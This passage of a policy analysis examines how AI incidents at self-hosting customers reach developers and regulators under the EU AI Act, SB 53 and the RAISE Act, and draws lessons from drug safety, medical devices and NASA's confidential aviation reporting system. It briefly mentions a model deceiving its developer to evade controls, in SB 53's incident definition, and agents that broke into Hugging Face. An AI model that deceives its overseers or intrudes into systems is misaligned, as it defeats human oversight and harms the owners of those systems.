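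Sometimes the developer and the provider have no contract. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider who gets a model through a cloud company may deal only with that company. Schnurr wrote for a research centre whose members include Microsoft and Apple. He worries mainly that developers will have to share too much information and pays less attention, at least in setting out the problem, to what information they might need to receive.

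A customer can also become a provider by turning a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. If a company builds its own hiring tool around an open-weight model and the tool fails, the company has to report to the authority. It has no outside provider to inform, and it doesn't have to tell the model's developer.

Providers have one formal way to raise problems with a model. They can complain to the European Commission that the developer has broken its legal duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. But a model can misread CVs even if its developer has met those duties.

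Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have their own reporting duty. Article 55, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, and most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The Commission provides a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

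Under the code, developers should monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. To find incidents, developers can search news coverage and research papers, and they should tell providers and users where to send reports. Much of this would work for a self-hosted model, and some of it resembles how the public learned of ChatBIT. But the code binds only the developers who signed it, so it doesn't require customers to complete an incident form they receive. The deadlines for reporting an incident range from two to 15 days and start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

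### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

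California's law covers only extreme events. The first kind is death or injury that results from someone stealing or altering the model's weights, or from the developer losing control of the model. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An allergy omission at a hospital would not qualify even if the patient died. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so much military use falls outside that part of the law.

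New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the period would run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

Neither state exempts self-hosted models, but customers don't have to report incidents. California lets members of the public report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee at a self-hosting company could report one. The office can decide whether to review the report, and it doesn't have to tell the developer.

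| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Customer | Provider, then importer or distributor and national authority | The customer identifies a serious incident | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | The provider or, where applicable, the customer becomes aware | 2, 10 or 15 days |
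| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Under the code, the developer learns that its model was involved | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | New York State | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

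### A hiring tool, then a defence ministry

Suppose a software firm in Munich builds a hiring tool on another company's model and first sells it in 2028. A manufacturer in Stuttgart runs the tool on its own servers. The model ranks applicants lower if their CVs show a gap for parental leave, and after six months a personnel officer notices that the tool has rarely shortlisted a mother.

If the manufacturer concludes that this is unlawful discrimination, it must tell the software firm and then the German authority. The software firm has up to 15 days to file its own report. If nobody can tell where the incident happened, perhaps because the applicants lived in several countries, the Commission's draft guidance uses the customer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The software firm investigates, adds an instruction to ignore employment gaps, and sends the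 manufacturer an update.

The German authority also has to notify the Commission, whose AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. But Article 73 doesn't require the Commission, the authority or the software firm to tell the developer, the only company that could correct the model for everyone. The firm might do so if it needed help, but in this case an extra instruction was enough, so the developer doesn't hear about the fault.

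If the developer had made the hiring tool itself, the manufacturer would report directly to the developer, and since the Omnibus the developer would report to the AI Office instead of the German authority.

Now suppose the German defence ministry runs the same model on an air-gapped network to help choose officers for secret posts, and the model marks down officers who have taken parental leave. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows, the AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so the ministry has no duty under the Act to report the fault to anyone. The ministry would not have received a warning either, because the developer never heard about the hiring tool and left the fault in the model.

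The boundary of this exclusion is uncertain. If the ministry also used the system to hire civilian accountants, it would be hard to argue that the purpose was exclusively military. Verfassungsblog adds that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which it covers. A police unit that tracks terrorists, for example, might do both kinds of work.

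If the ministry voluntarily told the developer about an incident, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office, because the exclusion covers AI systems while Article 55 regulates models. A lawyer could argue that it would not, since the Act defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI system and leaves national security to the member states. Until someone settles the question, a cautious ministry has another reason not to tell the developer.

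SB 53 and the RAISE Act would add no requirements in either case, even if the developer were American, because discrimination against job applicants is not a critical safety incident.

### Do these laws reward not looking?

Two developers with equally dangerous models can both obey California's reporting rule even if only one of them reports an attack. A developer that hosts its model and monitors accounts might discover that an attacker has used the model to shut down a power grid, causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would have to report this to the state within 15 days and face the state's questions. If an attacker did the same with a model sold only as sealed copies, and nobody traced the attack to the model, its developer would have nothing to report and would not be questioned.

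SB 53 reduces this problem a little. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, and could choose to search only the traffic on its own servers. The European rules go further, because "keep track of" in Article 55 and "actively" in Article 72 both require some effort to look.

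Even in Europe, a developer with less control over a system can have less monitoring and reporting to do. The Omnibus bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and requires reasonable safeguards against such misuse. Its recitals suggest methods for tracking and reporting misuse, but only for providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface. Demanding logs from a company that has none would be pointless, but this limit means a company can avoid the work by giving up control.

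Few developers are likely to choose how to sell a model just to avoid reporting incidents. Customers usually ask for self-hosting for their own reasons, and a developer that hosts its model gains far more from the data than it loses by filing reports. The incentive to avoid reporting matters more once the developer already can't see how a model is used. If it asks its air-gapped customers for quarterly fault reports, it may learn of incidents that it then has to report to a regulator, so its lawyers could reasonably advise it not to ask.

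A law could remove this incentive by requiring developers to make reasonable enquiries, and holding them responsible for what those enquiries would have revealed.

### How medical devices handle it

American rules on medical devices already work this way. A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The report must include information that the manufacturer could get by contacting the hospital, so it cannot just wait for the hospital to send it.

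Within 10 working days, hospitals must also tell the manufacturer about any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and report any such death to the FDA. If either the hospital or the manufacturer fails to report a death, the FDA may still learn of it from the other. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so near misses can go unreported too.

Germany requires hospitals and doctors to report suspected serious incidents to the national device regulator. EU device law then requires the regulator to make sure the manufacturer hears about them without delay. The AI Act does not require regulators to do the same for the developer of a model. Where an AI system is itself a medical device, incident reporting still falls mainly under the device rules, and the AI Act additionally requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights.

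This comparison is good evidence that a legal duty to report can cover organisations with highly confidential records. A hospital can report that a pump delivered the wrong dose without naming the patient or giving the manufacturer access to its network. The comparison does not show that hospitals report most of the incidents they should. It also does not help much with defence ministries, because what they use a model for is itself secret, unlike a hospital's use of a pump.

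The device rules also have a gap, because a hospital reports a faulty pump to the pump's manufacturer and not to the company that made the chip inside. This usually causes little trouble, since a manufacturer that traces the fault to the chip needs the chipmaker to fix it. But the software firm in Munich worked around its model's fault with one sentence, so it had no need to tell anyone. For reports to reach the developer, an AI reporting law would have to name the developer as a recipient or require the Commission to forward the reports it will already receive.

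## Why do customers report so few incidents, and would confidential reporting help?

A legal duty or contract clause to report failures has no effect until somebody knows that the model has failed. Someone at the self-hosting site has to notice the failure, attribute it to the model and raise it with whoever handles such problems. The organisation then has to approve a report for release and send it to the developer. Some failures are lost at each step, so the developer may hear about very few of them.

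### From 100 failures to less than one report

Suppose a self-hosted model fails 100 times in a year and staff notice 30 of the failures. They blame the model for 15 and attribute the rest to a bad scan or their own mistake. They raise three of those 15 within the organisation, which approves a tenth of the failures staff raise for reporting to the developer. The developer would then receive an average of 0.3 reports a year, or about one for every 333 failures.

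The rates are invented. The last column shows how many reports the developer would get if one rate rose to 100 per cent and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Rate | Failures left | What could raise the rate | Reports at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 30% | 30 | Random checks of answers; a vendor's engineer on site | 1 |
| They blame the model | 50% | 15 | Complete logs; an engineer who can repeat the request | 0.6 |
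| They raise it internally | 20% | 3 | A named contact; a short form; protection for the person reporting | 1.5 |
| The organisation clears a report | 10% | 0.3 | Permission in the contract; an agreed format; invented examples | 3 |
| Someone sends it to the developer | 100% | 0.3 | A law that names the developer as a recipient | 0.3 |

No single remedy would yield more than 3 reports. Doubling all of the first four rates would yield 4.8, 16 times as many as before. Software that searches the logs for faults could skip the first three steps, but someone would still have to clear its findings.

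Reporting rates would also differ between faults. For example, users notice refusals more readily than omissions. Serious failures are easier to notice than trivial ones, but lawyers may be less willing to release reports of them. The few reports that reach the developer would therefore be a poor guide to what goes wrong most often.

### What other fields have measured

Researchers can measure under-reporting only if they have a fuller count of the same events from another source. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug side effects, then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94 per cent of the side effects had not reached those systems. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

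Health workers do not usually need a security officer's approval to report a side effect. Without the clearance step, the invented example would yield 3 reports for every 100 failures, compared with about 6 for every 100 drug side effects. The example's first three rates may therefore be somewhat too low, but they are not absurd.

Serious side effects often went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80 per cent for the more serious reactions, compared with 95 per cent for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much better at one Australian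 centre, where 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, shows the later steps more clearly because victims can hardly fail to notice it or mistake the cause. From late July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the control panel of the Hive ransomware gang. It could therefore identify victims who had never contacted it, and it offered more than 1,300 of them keys to unlock their files, according to The Record.

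The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only about 20 per cent of the Hive ransomware group's victims had reported to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The estimate covers victims worldwide (Kochman, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, 2023). Former agents and officials told Axios they had expected a much lower figure. The victims included hospitals and schools that had lost access to their files, which gave them a much stronger reason to seek help than an office has when its model writes one bad summary.

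### Why people keep quiet

The most common reasons health workers don't report drug side effects are mundane. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to recognise a reaction or where to report it, came up in 86 per cent of them, and procrastination and lack of time or interest in 85 per cent. Only 29 per cent mentioned fear of a lawsuit, and 28 per cent the belief that a single case would add nothing to medical knowledge. These are shares of studies, not of people, and the studies rely on health workers' own explanations for not reporting.

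Some health workers don't report adverse drug reactions because they never recognise one. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals and found that 55 had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one.

Staff who use AI models have similar reasons not to report problems. A caseworker who finds a court order missing from a summary may not know whether this counts as an incident or the ordinary inaccuracy the terms warn about. She can add the missing line in a minute, while a report might take an hour. She may also doubt that a developer in another country would change anything because of one file, especially if nobody answered her last report.

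An employer has more to fear from reporting an incident than the employee who reports it. Ransomware victims worry that investigators will demand broad access to their networks, or that someone will name them in later litigation, according to Axios. A hospital may fear that a patient will use its report in court, and a ministry may fear press coverage of a system that loses court orders. Secrecy rules can also block reports from classified networks.

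A promise of confidentiality would ease fears of lawsuits and bad publicity, but it would do little about ignorance or lack of time, which come up far more often in the drug studies.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*. AOPA, a pilots' association, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said it did not know what to do with the information. An office that warns only its own caseworkers to look out for missing court orders is in much the same position as United.

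In the spring of 1975, the FAA set up a reporting scheme, promising not to use reports against the people who sent them and offering to waive some penalties. Pilots and others in aviation still distrusted the scheme, because the agency that received their reports could also punish them. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who was director of the system that replaced the FAA's, blames the same fear of punishment for the poor results of incident reporting schemes since the 1940s.

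The FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA had expertise in aviation and a research interest in human error, but no power to discipline anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alert bulletins, 108 of which drew a response from the FAA or others. The FAA still provides much of the money, so people can apparently trust the organization that receives their reports even when the regulator funds it.

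Anyone involved in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and they can call the reporter with questions. The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip, which NASA date-stamps and returns as proof of the report, without keeping a copy of the strip. Analysts also remove the names of other people and companies, and anything else that might identify them. NASA then destroys the original report.

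By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

ASRS also gives people reason to think reporting is worthwhile. According to Reynard, the returned strip comes with a letter of thanks and, where possible, a personal note from an analyst. A monthly newsletter prints lessons from other people's reports. In 2023, an alert about confusing markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted "X" on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway.

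### Does immunity protect the careless?

Reporters get two protections. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action. Under the waiver of punishment, the FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for the waiver. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The person must also prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known of it. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports of these with the names attached.

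One objection is that a careless pilot can fly at the wrong height, nearly hit another aircraft and avoid suspension by filing a report. People argued about this in the 1970s, and the FAA narrowed the original waiver in July 1979. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have brought down the programme.

The FAA arguably gives up less than it seems to. It can still investigate with its own evidence, and a pilot who uses the waiver after a recorded violation cannot use it again for five years. Without protection, many reporters would have kept quiet, and the FAA could neither have punished them nor acted on their warnings. Some carelessness does go unpunished, since an inadvertent mistake may still be negligent. Reynard believes a reporting system could perhaps do without the waiver, but he calls use immunity "essential".

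### What two million reports cannot show

ASRS data cannot establish how often anything happens because, as NASA warns, voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. Reports fell by 39 per cent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but the count alone does not show whether each flight became safer.

Knowing roughly what share of incidents goes unreported would still leave the total very uncertain. Suppose an AI developer received 10 reports of omitted court orders and assumed that under-reporting was the same as for drugs. If 82 per cent of cases went unreported, there were about 56 omissions, and if 98 per cent did, there were 500. Those two percentages span only the middle half of the drug studies.

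NASA's analysts are not allowed to check a report by contacting other people, so a sincere account can still be wrong. They also have limited time. Before she retired in 2018, the system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

ASRS must also rely on others to correct the hazards reported to it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators cited the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data as part of the probable cause, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). AI developers can also ignore warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

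### The databases that AI already has

Several organisations already collect reports about AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of the best known, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 905 and 657 entries in May 2024. ASRS receives more reports in four working days than the two databases held in total. Anyone may submit an entry to either database, but neither offers an incentive to do so. The two also record different details, which makes them hard to combine.

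*FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of reporting forms, describes the AI Incident Database as a collection of incidents that have appeared in the news. The database can therefore include a scandal such as the military chatbot built on Llama, but it is unlikely to include a missing court order that a caseworker quietly corrected.

Other channels have narrower purposes. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, takes reports of attacks on AI systems. Mozilla's 0DIN pays people who find security flaws and coordinates with the affected companies. The caseworker was not attacked and has not found a security flaw, so neither channel suits her well. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) cites earlier research that found no standard definitions, formats or incentives for reporting AI incidents.

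Recent proposals borrow from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events and cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reports. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of significant AI incidents in finance. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and set up independent investigators. The paper warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

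A confidential system can work alongside a compulsory one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects reporters and requires names to be removed. The paper suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the AI Act requires from providers.

### Who could receive the reports?

An organization that collected confidential AI incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, would need to understand the technology and have no power to punish and no stake in what the reports say. Developers understand the technology best, but they can suspend a customer and may not want a record of their models' faults. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so it would face the same distrust that the FAA did in 1975.

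A government institute that tests models without regulating them, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be a better choice. MITRE is another possibility, since it already takes reports from the public and works with government agencies that handle secrets. Customers might still worry that either would pass reports to the governments that fund it. NASA overcame a similar worry partly by giving pilots' unions and other groups seats on a committee that advises on ASRS. Hospitals, banks and public-sector unions could sit on a similar committee for AI incident reports.

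Immunity would be harder to copy than the body that receives reports. The FAA could credibly promise pilots immunity because it was the authority they feared. A hospital that reports a missed allergy may fear a regulator, the patient's lawyer and the developer whose terms it broke, and nobody can promise immunity on behalf of all three. Only a law could keep the report out of court, and it would have to let the patient still use the medical record and the nurse's testimony.

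Confidential reporting could also protect negligent customers. A hospital might let a model summarise records without any checks and file a protected report after each near miss. The FAA's five-year rule would not suit a large hospital, which could have several faults a month, mostly caused by the model. A better limit might be to withdraw protection from a customer that has failed to act on a warning about a fault.

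Even with good protection for those who report, reporting would probably be less common than in aviation. A pilot who files a report within 10 days of an incident may avoid losing their licence, but a caseworker has no licence at risk when a model leaves out a court order, so she has nothing comparable to gain from reporting it.

She could, however, go straight to the receiver, as a pilot can without asking the airline. Suppose that with this option staff raised 40 per cent of the failures they noticed and blamed on the model, double the earlier share, and that the receiver's help with removing names increased the share of those reported outside the organisation to 50 per cent. The 100 failures in the example would then yield 3 reports instead of 0.3. The 85 failures that nobody noticed or blamed on the model would still go unreported.

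### Enough detail to reproduce the fault

An ASRS report is useful without names because it mostly explains what people did and why. By Reynard's count in the mid-1990s, more than 70 per cent of the reports involved human error, and the person who made the error could often explain it. The caseworker can explain why she nearly missed the court order, even though she can't explain why the model missed it. Perhaps the summary looked complete and she had 12 more to read. Developers rarely learn this from logs, so her account is useful even if no engineer can reproduce the fault.

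An engineer trying to reproduce the omission will need details that could identify the customer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. A report that read "Omission, long document, public sector" would protect the office well but give the engineer almost nothing to test. The paper therefore suggests different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing a fault and for use in court.

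An analyst could produce the more detailed version through a telephone call like NASA's. Before returning the caseworker's contact details, the analyst could help her write an invented case file with the same features, then run it on the receiver's own copy of the model. If the model left out the court order again, the analyst could send the invented file to the developer and delete everything else. AI reports would be easier to check than aviation reports in this respect, because NASA cannot restage a near collision.

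The method would fail if the office had fine-tuned its model, because the receiver's copy might behave differently. It also depends on asking the right questions early, since nobody can call the caseworker back once her details are gone. A developer with only three air-gapped customers might guess which one had sent the report, no matter what the receiver removed from it. The receiver could wait until several customers had reported similar faults, but if the fault were dangerous, the delay could leave other sites exposed to it.

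### Could classified users take part?

An officer who described a secret operation to a civilian reporting body could be committing a crime, and even protections like those of ASRS would not cover that. Classified users would therefore need a separate reporting system inside the classified network, with cleared staff who did not command the people reporting.

Airlines already use a two-stage arrangement like this. Many run their own reporting programmes, in which the FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes to their company. Most of these programmes support sharing the reports with ASRS. A defence ministry could likewise collect full reports internally and release only invented examples that reproduce a fault.

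According to NASA, reporters in such closed systems may hold back, and the organisation may be tempted to suppress whatever makes it look bad. If it shares nothing, other users cannot learn from its incidents, as happened before the TWA crash. A defence ministry could hide embarrassing faults more easily than an airline, because it could classify them as secret and few outsiders could challenge the decision.

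Customers on a classified network can receive warnings much more easily than they can send them. Military safety publications have often reprinted ASRS's newsletter, according to Reynard. Similarly, a ministry that never sends a report could still test its own model for the faults that other customers had found.
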